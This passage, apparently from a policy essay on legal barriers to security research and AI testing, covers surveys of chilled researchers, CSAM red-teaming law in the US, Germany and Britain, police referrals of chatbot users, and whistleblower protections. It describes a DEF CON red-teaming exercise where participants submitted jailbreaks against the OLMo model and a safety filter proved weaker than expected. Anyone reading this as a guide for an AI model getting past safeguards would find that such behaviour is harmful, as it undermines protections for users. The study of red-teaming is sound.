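The most recent survey is *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), by two journalists who cover data breaches. It collected 112 responses between December 2025 and January 2026, 90 from security researchers and the rest from journalists. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat, more than twice the share in 2017. This doesn't show that threats have become more common, because the announcement said the survey was about threats and probably attracted people who had received them.

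Among respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of those who gave in said that their employer had made the decision, or that they had no lawyer. Overall, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work. This figure includes threats from criminals, some of them violent, as well as threats of lawsuits, so it is a poor estimate of what legal protection could change.

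Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experienced legal risk, and 8 lawyers and other professionals who support such researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Some had abandoned projects or withheld results. Others kept private collections of vulnerabilities that they were afraid to report. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the collection and for silence, and the researcher said they had considered the offer but refused it.

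*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the same study, reports that participants named contract law as a source of risk far more often than anti-hacking law. This makes the findings more relevant to AI testers, who usually break a contract too. Some participants also felt a duty to report despite the danger, even when they had found a flaw by accident. In the decision rule, a sense of duty raises b, the value a person gets from reporting.

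The interviewers looked for people who had faced legal trouble, so they cannot estimate how many researchers have stayed silent out of fear. The 36 interviews do establish that people hoard vulnerabilities and that unreported flaws can attract buyers, but not that hoarding happens "at scale," as Disclose.io's account of the study, *Above the Parapets* (2026), claims.

### People who test AI models

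No comparable survey of AI testers seems to have appeared by late 2026. The main evidence is still the informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues summarized in 2024. They took part in these discussions themselves, and people who had already decided to work on safe harbors were likely to notice the problems a safe harbor would solve.

Even so, only half of the summary's six themes concern reluctance to test or disclose. The others are favoritism in who gets access, a lack of agreed norms, and outsiders' limited view of commercial models. The summary also attributes some of the reluctance to a lack of guidance, since researchers did not know whether to warn a company before publishing or whether to release the prompts that had worked. Someone who shares a jailbreak only with close colleagues because of this uncertainty may be trying to act responsibly, and a clear norm might change her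 behavior more than a promise not to sue.

Longpre and colleagues also describe a preference for milder attacks. This fits the security surveys better, because fear affected what people chose to study in those surveys too. AI testers may even be more cautious than security researchers, because they can lose their accounts, while a manufacturer can't take back a router that a researcher has bought. Interviews with companies about testing for child sexual abuse material offer more specific evidence, but only about a kind of test that carries unusually severe criminal penalties.

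### Companies that avoid written findings

Fear of a lawsuit can also stop a company from writing down what went wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023) studied what lawyers do after a cyberattack. They interviewed companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers, according to Baker (*The Cyberlaw Podcast*, 2022).

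The lawyers rely on attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications made for legal advice out of court, and on a related protection for documents prepared for litigation. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reported that, to preserve that confidentiality, lawyers limit and shape what employees and outside consultants write. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* notes that they influence routine risk assessments in the same way, so this can begin before any attack.

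Suppose an investigator finds that attackers got in through a server that nobody had updated for a year. A written report would help the company's engineers fix the cause, but it would help customers prove negligence. If the investigator explains the problem to the company's lawyer by phone, the customers' lawyers have no document to demand. But the engineers may never get a precise account, and other companies with the same weakness will learn nothing.

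These interviews are better evidence of behavior than a survey about worries, because the interviewees described how they do their jobs. They don't show how many attacks go undocumented, or whether companies would write more if they had less to fear. Some interviewees also had a financial interest, since forensic investigators sell the reports that lawyers discourage. A breach lawyer could argue that without confidentiality, employees would tell her less and the company would understand the attack even less well.

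AI companies have similar reasons to avoid written findings, but the evidence that they act on those reasons is indirect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of cyber insurance to propose rules for insuring AI agents. Insurers would encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, even if the company's lawyer would prefer that no report exist. Victims might try to obtain the insurer's copy, however, so the company would still have a reason to keep it vague. The paper also recommends that governments set up an anonymized database for voluntary reports and make companies disclose severe incidents.

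### When fear cannot be the reason

Public incident databases allow a crude check on whether people stay silent even when they have nothing to fear, as they should if the main obstacles to reporting are inconvenience and lack of reward. The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and relied largely on news coverage. Anyone may submit an incident, and passing on a newspaper article about a car crash does not incriminate the person who submits it. Yet four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. Legal fear can't explain why so few others took part, but lack of time, interest or awareness probably can. The check is less informative about people with inside knowledge, whose accounts rarely reach such a database.

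A larger test took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how organizers invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The hackers had permission, a place to send reports and a prize fund of $10,000. The software recorded every prompt and answer, which in other circumstances would be a log of the tester's violations. In the decision rule, the event raised b, lowered the effort c and brought the added legal risk close to zero.

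Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400. A report had to show that the model broke a claim in its documentation, that the problem mattered and that the evidence supported it. The reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because a participant had shown one example of a familiar kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. Most submissions were attempts to get past the safeguards.

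This led to a dispute over what a single successful prompt was worth. One security engineer submitted several jailbreaks and was frustrated when the reviewers rejected them. The reviewers then created a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. By the end of the first day, so many jailbreaks were arriving that the reviewers excluded them from the $50 prize, which frustrated the engineer again. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to demonstrate broader failures, and he earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early small payments.

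Other disagreements concerned what counted as a flaw. The reviewers struggled to judge whether some answers were harmful, since an answer that is illegal or offensive in one country may be acceptable in another. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The institute had elsewhere ruled out using the model for legal advice, but the document participants received didn't say so, and the reviewers changed it. While checking reports, they also found that their own safety filter was more permissive than they expected, because when it detected a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer.

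The exercise shows that people will report AI flaws when they have permission, a channel and a reward. It can't show which of these mattered, because everyone who took part had all three, and people who attend a hacking conference already enjoy this work. Many reports became useful only after staff explained what was missing, so a company that promised not to sue but replied with form letters would probably still lose useful reports. McGregor and colleagues, including Shayne Longpre, who led the 2024 safe-harbor paper, nevertheless want a safe harbor for testing outside formal programs.

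### Why silence is hard to count

Nobody knows how many flaws people find but don't report. *Research Threats*, a catalogue that Disclose.io maintains, lists known cases in which companies or governments threatened researchers, including one in which a city took a researcher to court after a ransomware attack. The catalogue doesn't provide a rate, because it leaves out researchers who reported without trouble and those who stayed silent.

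Surveys have biases in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger. People who have received threats may be more eager to answer, which would inflate the figures. The most frightened people may have left the field or may avoid putting anything in writing, which would lower the figures.

Researchers can also have reasons other than legal fear for limiting what they disclose. In interviews described in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, their reasons included legal risk, possible harm to other people and their own reputations. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out that a researcher may not be able to separate the reasons for her own decision.

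Comparing reporting before and after a legal change could help show whether legal fear reduces it. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, Belgium's 2023 law and Portugal's 2026 law are possible test cases, and other fields have longer records of report numbers after immunity was granted. But the number of reports also depends on how many flaws people find, and AI is changing that quickly. *Above the Parapets* cites Anthropic's count of 1,596 vulnerabilities that its Claude Mythos model found in 281 open-source projects. A rise in Portuguese reports during 2026 could therefore come from better tools rather than the law. Comparing Portugal with Spain over the same months would partly solve this problem if security researchers in both countries adopted the tools at a similar rate.

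### An experiment that could separate the causes

Unlike earlier investigators, a company that runs its own AI model can search its logs for successful jailbreaks that nobody reported. It could divide its users at random into four groups and send each group a different message.

| Message | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Baseline |
| Link to a short reporting form | No message | An easy channel |
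| Link, plus a promise of no lawsuit, police report or account closure | Link alone | Legal protection |
| Link, plus $500 for a useful report | Link alone | A reward |

The company would then calculate the share of successful jailbreakers in each group who reported what they had found. Its search would miss some jailbreaks, but the comparison would still be fair if the search missed them equally often in every group. The company would have to send the messages to users regardless of what their logs contained. If only jailbreakers received one, they would guess that the company had already noticed them, which would raise p, the chance of punishment if they said nothing.

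The number of people needed depends on how rare reporting is. For the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who report. Suppose 2% of jailbreakers reported when they had only the form, and 4% did when they also had the promise. The company would need about 1,140 successful jailbreakers in each group. The DEF CON event would have been much too small, but a company with many millions of users should have enough.

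The company should also count how many people in each group started testing after the message arrived. Otherwise it would miss the effect on people who never start, which the security surveys suggest is the largest. To be fair to the users who received no promise, it would have to treat their reports just as leniently. Outside researchers should analyze the results and publish them whatever they show, since a company might prefer not to learn that its terms of service were keeping flaws hidden.

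A company that agreed to all this would probably be friendlier to testers than most, and its users might trust it more, so the effect could differ at other companies. The experiment also couldn't measure the value of a promise from prosecutors, because only a government could offer that to some testers and not to others.

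## Testing AI models for child sexual abuse material

Most AI testers face little risk of prosecution, but those who test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are an exception. If an image generator's safeguards fail during such a test, the tester has an illegal image on her computer, and neither her good intentions nor a company's safe harbor makes it legal.

### What US law forbids

American law distinguishes images of real children from wholly invented ones. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people for keeping CSAM of real children even in their own homes. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to let Congress ban virtual images on the same grounds. Prosecutors can still charge people over invented images that are obscene. Roughly, an image is obscene if an average person would find it prurient and patently offensive and it lacks serious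 literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Producing such an image carries a sentence of five to twenty years.

A tester could argue that an image she generated had scientific value, but a jury would probably consider whether the image itself had that value. The argument is untested, and few lawyers would want a client to rely on it. The tester also can't be sure beforehand which rules will apply, because a model trained on photographs may produce the likeness of a real child.

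A recent appeal shows how little legal protection there is. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children, and of sending such images to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because a 1969 Supreme Court decision recognized a right to keep obscene material at home. The judges were uneasy about applying that rule to realistic AI images but wrote that they were "not free to redraw" the Supreme Court's lines. The charges for producing and distributing the images remain.

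The ruling does little to protect testers, who have to produce an image before they can possess it and usually work on a company's servers rather than at home. It binds federal courts in only three states and concerns only Anderegg's circumstances. Even this protection may not last. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that the case shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law for generative AI.

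Federal law also has a narrow defense for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. The defense suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it doesn't cover producing one, and a test thorough enough to be useful would soon exceed the two-image limit.

### Why a company that looks harder takes on more duties

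Online providers must report apparent CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The duty begins when a provider learns of the material, and the law doesn't require anyone to search for it. Since the REPORT Act of May 2024, providers must also preserve what they report for a year. A company that searches its users' output therefore takes on work that it could mostly avoid by not searching. It must report, store and protect whatever it finds, and it risks a penalty if it handles any of this badly.

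In practice, providers do not sort real images from computer-generated ones before reporting them. Pfefferkorn predicted in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that platforms would report both kinds, although prosecutors and courts have to tell them apart. She and a colleague later found that companies, including some AI companies, were reporting AI-made images but often failed to tick the reporting form's "Generative AI" box. In *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (Techdirt, 2025), she linked this finding to a provision of the bill that carries civil penalties of $50,000 to $250,000.

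Congress wrote the reporting rules with users' files in mind, and the rules fit a company's own tests badly. Suppose a company's testers produced 200 suspect images before a release. The engineers would want to fix the model and delete the images. The lawyers would have to decide whether the company had to report each image, and whether keeping it for a year was a legal duty or a further offense. If they reported all the images, NCMEC would receive 200 files that involved no child in danger, and every report would describe the acts of the company's own staff. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company not to run the test.

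### What the interviews found

Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu of Stanford University studied AI-generated CSAM by interviewing 52 people, including staff of online platforms, police, legislators, educators and victims. The interviews ran from June 2024 to May 2025 (Stanford HAI's *Student Misuse of AI-Powered Undress Apps*). They concluded that legal risk "is hindering CSAM red teaming efforts for mainstream AI model-building ..." (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

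Testing is only one part of Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which is mostly about schools and "nudify" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The interviewees included NCMEC staff, a victim's parent and a victim's lawyer, but the team could not secure interviews with firms that sell AI red teaming, which might have said how often clients cancel such work. AI companies also have some interest in blaming the law for tests they don't run. Still, the finding is more convincing than the general surveys of security researchers, because here the interviewees' fear matches the text of the statutes.

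Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, says much the same, though it has no model to sell. David Rust-Smith, one of its senior engineers, said Thorn would do more red teaming itself but holds back because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky" legally (Mithani (2025), *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM.

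Rust-Smith's complaint is about uncertainty, so some of the testing Thorn gives up may be lawful. Giving up lawful testing for that reason is a chilling effect in the strict sense. Where producing the image is plainly a crime, the law is working as written, and only a change in the law or a firm commitment from prosecutors not to bring charges would help, because clearer guidance would not be enough.

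Some testing continues. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI agreed in 2024 to follow principles from Thorn that include red teaming for CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details. Few companies discuss this work publicly, possibly for legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it is.

Companies can also reduce the danger without producing illegal images, for example by removing pictures of children from the training data. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that this may not be enough. In preliminary results, her team's model could still generate images of a subject after filters had removed about 94% of the training images of it. A developer that relies on filtering may therefore overestimate its model's safety.

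### Developers and researchers in Germany

Developers who avoid testing may still face prosecution for what their users do. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk under German law. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analyzed hypothetical cases in which a user made CSAM with an AI model, then resolved their disagreements.

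The user would be the main offender, but the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so in a company the person responsible would be its legal representative rather than its programmers. An independent developer, or an academic who publishes a model, would personally risk prosecution.

Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but knowingly accepting the risk of CSAM can be enough. Terms of use that forbid users to make CSAM don't protect the provider, and could be used as evidence that it foresaw the danger. Up-to-date safeguards are much better protection, since they can reduce the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates. For a downloadable model, those safeguards must be up to date when the user downloads it, which may be years after a researcher published it and stopped maintaining it.

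In Germany, a provider that unknowingly stores users' illegal images is not criminally liable for storing them, but it must remove or block them without delay once it knows about them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also advise providers to shut down a service if its model is known to produce CSAM and other measures fail.

The study recommends red teaming as one of the safeguards but does not analyze whether a tester who produces an illegal image would commit an offense. A German developer could therefore be blamed for weak safeguards while having no clear permission to test them. The danger is still theoretical, since Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case pending against a provider of generative AI. They note that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary, an internet provider, a two-year suspended sentence because users had reached CSAM through its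 service. A higher court overturned the conviction, but German providers waited until 2007 for a law that settled the question.

### Britain's authorized testers

The United Kingdom has gone furthest toward permitting these tests. Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM is illegal there even if the child is fictional, so developers and child-protection groups could not test models directly. Most companies relied instead on "indirect and imperfect methods," according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

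The government's Crime and Policing Bill created a further problem for testers by making it an offense, with up to five years in prison, to possess or supply an AI model adapted to make CSAM. Anyone who obtained such a model to study it would have broken the law, so the original bill let ministers authorize tests of these models. On November 12, 2025, the government proposed a wider power that also covers ordinary AI models. It extends to extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made without consent, and advice on grooming children, as the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in a letter to another peer (Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*).

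The bill became law in April 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a tester gets protection only after several steps:

1. The government drafts regulations that create a defense to the listed offenses. It must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorizes particular testers, sets conditions and may charge them a fee.
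4. An authorized tester who is accused of one of the listed offenses can rely on the defense.

AISI expects the government to authorize a small number of organizations, such as AI developers and charities. CARE, a Christian campaign group, says testers may come from the technology industry and child-protection charities (*Government to allow testing of AI systems*, 2025). The government could also authorize officials. Parliament would not vote on individual testers, and the Home Office argued that ministers need to be able to add or change them quickly (UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*).

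AISI and the Home Office planned to work out the safeguards with industry, police, academics and child-safety groups. The safeguards are meant to stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect testers' wellbeing. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorization. The regulations may also create an offense, punishable by a fine, for testers who break their conditions. They will need to make clear whether such a tester also loses the defense, because without it a tester could be prosecuted for making CSAM over a lapse in record-keeping.

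The testing power took effect on June 29, 2026, but it only allows ministers to make regulations. They do not appear to have made any by early December, so it seems nobody has been authorized to test under the scheme. For now, British developers have much the same legal problem as before the Act.

The scheme will still have gaps once it is running. The Act's list of offenses omits those in the Computer Misuse Act, so a charity that broke into a company's system to test the company's model could still face prosecution for unauthorized access. The defense also does not apply in American courts, which matters to a developer with staff and servers in both countries.

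AISI warns that checks before release can't fully prevent abuse, particularly when people download models and run them on their own computers. That limits how many images the scheme could prevent. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. Mithani reports that many such images come from open-source models whose training data included images of real abuse. The makers of these models are unlikely to ask for permission to test them.

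Another section of the Act lets ministers extend the duty to report CSAM, which already applies to some online services, to services that generate content with AI. The government must tell Parliament by December 31, 2026, what progress it has made on using this power, unless it has already put forward draft regulations. If the reporting duty took effect before the testing defense, British companies would face the same problem as American ones, because learning more would bring new duties without giving them permission to test for CSAM.

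### Proposals in the United States

In September 2025 Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether models produce CSAM. Congress does not appear to have enacted any since, and no prominent bill would provide it. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to find and remove known CSAM from their training data, but it would not permit anyone to check what a finished model produces. The REPORT Act dealt with how long companies must keep evidence. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own CSAM laws, but testers there can still face federal charges.

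Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow safe harbor for testing. She suggests the REPORT Act as a model because it dealt with one practical problem and passed the Senate unanimously. A testing bill would be harder to pass because, she told Mithani, some people in Congress see any legal relief for testing as a favor to large technology companies, which they would rather punish.

Without a statute, the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute such tests, much as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, so companies might reasonably hesitate to build a testing program that keeps records of every image. The Department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn pointed out that it could not do this for the whole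 industry.

### Offenders who pose as testers

The objection that immunity gives dishonest people an excuse is stronger here than for other kinds of testing, because any exemption would attract people who want CSAM, and an offender's files might resemble a tester's. Anderegg's résumé described a software engineer with a background in AI models. The allegation that he sent images to a minor would defeat any claim that he was a researcher, but that claim would be harder to disprove for an offender with the same résumé who shared nothing. An exemption based only on purpose would give such a person a defense to argue at trial.

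Pfefferkorn's answer is to protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. A court could check this from employment records, without guessing at anyone's motives. An offender acting alone at home would not qualify. He could still try to get hired or set up his own company, so the employer would also need to supervise the work, limit access to the images and record what each tester did. The British scheme answers the same objection by having the government choose the testers. This makes sham companies less of a problem, but the scheme will probably admit fewer people.

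Either approach would leave out most independent researchers. An academic who suspected that a popular image generator had weak safeguards would need a contract from the company she wanted to investigate, and the company could refuse or choose someone less critical. If the model's maker had disappeared or was anonymous, there might be nobody to sign a contract with. Thorn's engineers would face a similar problem with any model whose maker had not invited them to examine it.

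A conviction would be so damaging that even a small chance of prosecution could deter such a researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would value avoiding a conviction at $3 million, and that testing a model and reporting the result would raise her chance of conviction by half a percentage point. Her expected loss would be $15,000, far more than the credit for a typical finding is worth. She could still report a suspected weakness to the company without testing it, but the company's employees would then have to confirm it. In the United States, they have no clear permission to do so either.

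It is reasonable to bar independent researchers from producing these images, because the material does harm if it leaks and someone posing as a tester would do more damage here than in almost any other kind of AI testing. A government could partly make up for the loss of their testing by requiring an authorized body to look into credible warnings from outsiders. Researchers could then report a problem without ever possessing an image, and the body would have to look into credible reports even if the company ignored them.

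## Users and employees who took part in what they report

Most people who see an AI system do something dangerous are ordinary users or employees of the company that built it. A tester can explain why she had a forbidden conversation with a chatbot, but users and employees may have no such explanation, and their most useful report may describe their own worst decision.

### What a user's own logs contain

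A scammer who gets a real bank customer's details from a chatbot can't report the leak without exposing his own attempted fraud. A woman who sees her roommate get weapon instructions from a chatbot is safer, because her own chatbot account contains nothing she has to explain. But if they share an account, the company can't easily tell who typed what.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles misuse. Software flags suspicious conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can ban the user, close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, though he can appeal. They notify the police when they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." Attempted fraud would not normally meet that test, so the scammer who reported the leak would be much more likely to lose his account than to face a police investigation.

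If a user says nothing, his log may never be read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. If so, p in the decision rule is small, while reporting raises q because it leads an employee directly to the conversation.

Sexual images of children are an exception to this high threshold because providers must report them. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. A user who complains that a model made such an image may in effect be reporting his own account.

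### Tumbler Ridge and referrals to the police

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were angry to learn that the company scanned their conversations. Six months later, the company faced complaints that it had done too little.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned the account, but had not told the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not doing so. Within days, in its statement of April 28, OpenAI replaced "may refer" with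 a plain commitment to notify the police, and explained that it could do this even if a user had not spelled out a target, a method or a time.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court on September 21. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports 38 Tumbler Ridge cases against the company in that court. The central claim extends the duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California decision about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill someone. No court has applied that duty to an AI company, and OpenAI has not yet answered the allegations on their merits.

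The lawsuits push companies to refer more people, whatever the court decides. A company that fails to warn the police about a killer may face dozens of lawsuits, while one that reports a harmless user risks little more than bad publicity. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests, so outsiders cannot tell how fast referrals are growing. Referrals are still rare, at about one per quarter for every four million of the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025.

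In two of these cases, the authorities reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a former Goldman Sachs analyst who had described plans to murder his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to stalking and threat charges and received eight years' probation. A deputy who read two months of his messages noted that the file did not include ChatGPT's replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only his client's queries, as Rijo reported.

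Giving investigators only the user's half of a conversation would be especially unfair to someone reporting a flaw. If a scammer reported that a chatbot had revealed a stranger's bank details unprompted, for example, investigators would see his attempted fraud but not the leak.

Police can also ask AI companies for users' conversations. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant before the company gives US police what a user typed, but allows a subpoena for other account data. OpenAI normally tells the user first, unless the law forbids it or someone could be in danger. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

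### Chatbot conversations in court

The police may be able to get a user's chatbot conversations without going through the company. When FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, they seized devices from his home under a warrant. The devices held about 31 documents recording his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Heppner had used Claude to work out his defense after he learned that he was under investigation, and he later shared the results with his lawyers. He argued that attorney-client privilege therefore protected the documents.

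In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the argument that Heppner's conversations with Claude were privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the conversations were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy reserved a right to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers also had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff thought this last point was a closer question, and suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if they had. He also held that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege for that information.

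A frightened reporter could easily make the same mistake. The scammer might ask a chatbot whether he could go to prison for reporting the leak and, to get an accurate answer, describe exactly what he had done, creating a second confession more complete than the first. If he then pasted a lawyer's advice into the chatbot to have it explained, he could lose protection for that advice too.

Other judges don't have to follow Rakoff. On the day he announced his decision, another federal court reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The plaintiff in that civil case was representing herself, so the material she prepared with AI was her own legal work. A person with no lawsuit under way and no lawyer is probably closer to Heppner's position than to hers.

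Employees have reason to be careful too. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning also reaches some business services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions. An engineer who asked her employer's AI assistant about reporting a safety failure would create a record that her employer could read right away.

### Whether users report less

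Nobody appears to have measured whether fear of bans, police referrals or court evidence stops users from reporting dangerous answers. The evidence consists of angry reactions and plausible arguments. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, suggests that people who fear monitoring may censor themselves, so that those who need help stay hidden. It offers no data, and it is about people who stop confiding in a chatbot and so have nothing to report, unlike the scammer, who has seen a real flaw and keeps quiet about it.

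OpenAI could provide some evidence on whether fear deters users from reporting dangerous answers. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, and could include the number of users who reported such answers each month. A fall after August 2025, or after news of the Florida arrest, would suggest that fear matters, though better safeguards would also reduce reports. Dividing the number of reports by the number of dangerous answers that OpenAI found in its own logs would largely correct for that. OpenAI has not listed the figures it will publish.

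### Which employees the law protects

British Columbia's account of the overruled recommendation comes from insiders who talked to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No outside tester could have discovered it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections and safe harbors for outside evaluators. SB 53, the California law that followed, took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers but has no safe harbor for outside evaluators.

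A 2019 European Union directive protects whistleblowers, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The extension was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill went to the committee that handles labor law, and Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

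| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, poor responses to serious dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
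| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Protected against | Retaliation, and contracts that forbid the disclosure | Retaliation, and liability for making the disclosure | Retaliation, and contracts that sign these rights away |

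SB 53 is the narrowest of these laws. It would not protect a salesperson who reported an alarming test result, because managing safety risk is not her job. An OpenAI employee who had warned the state attorney general about one dangerous user would also have struggled to meet its threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but only for disclosures of suspected lawbreaking, and no court has yet held that an AI company must warn the police. The federal bill would fit the OpenAI employee's case better, because it covers reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

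None of the three clearly protects the people who went to the newspaper. SB 53 and the federal bill do not cover disclosures to the press. The European directive allows public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

Contracts can silence staff as effectively as dismissal. In 2024 a group of insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's employment agreements had discouraged them from warning regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact the Commission. A 2016 federal law also protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. That law doesn't cover disclosures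 to journalists.

### Employees who took part

Suppose people are hurt after the engineer in the earlier example switches off a filter to meet a release date, and she tells the California attorney general what happened. If SB 53 covers her, her employer may not dismiss her for reporting this, but may still dismiss her for switching off the filter. Once she has shown that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That is much easier when her own report describes a good reason for dismissal than when the company has to invent one.

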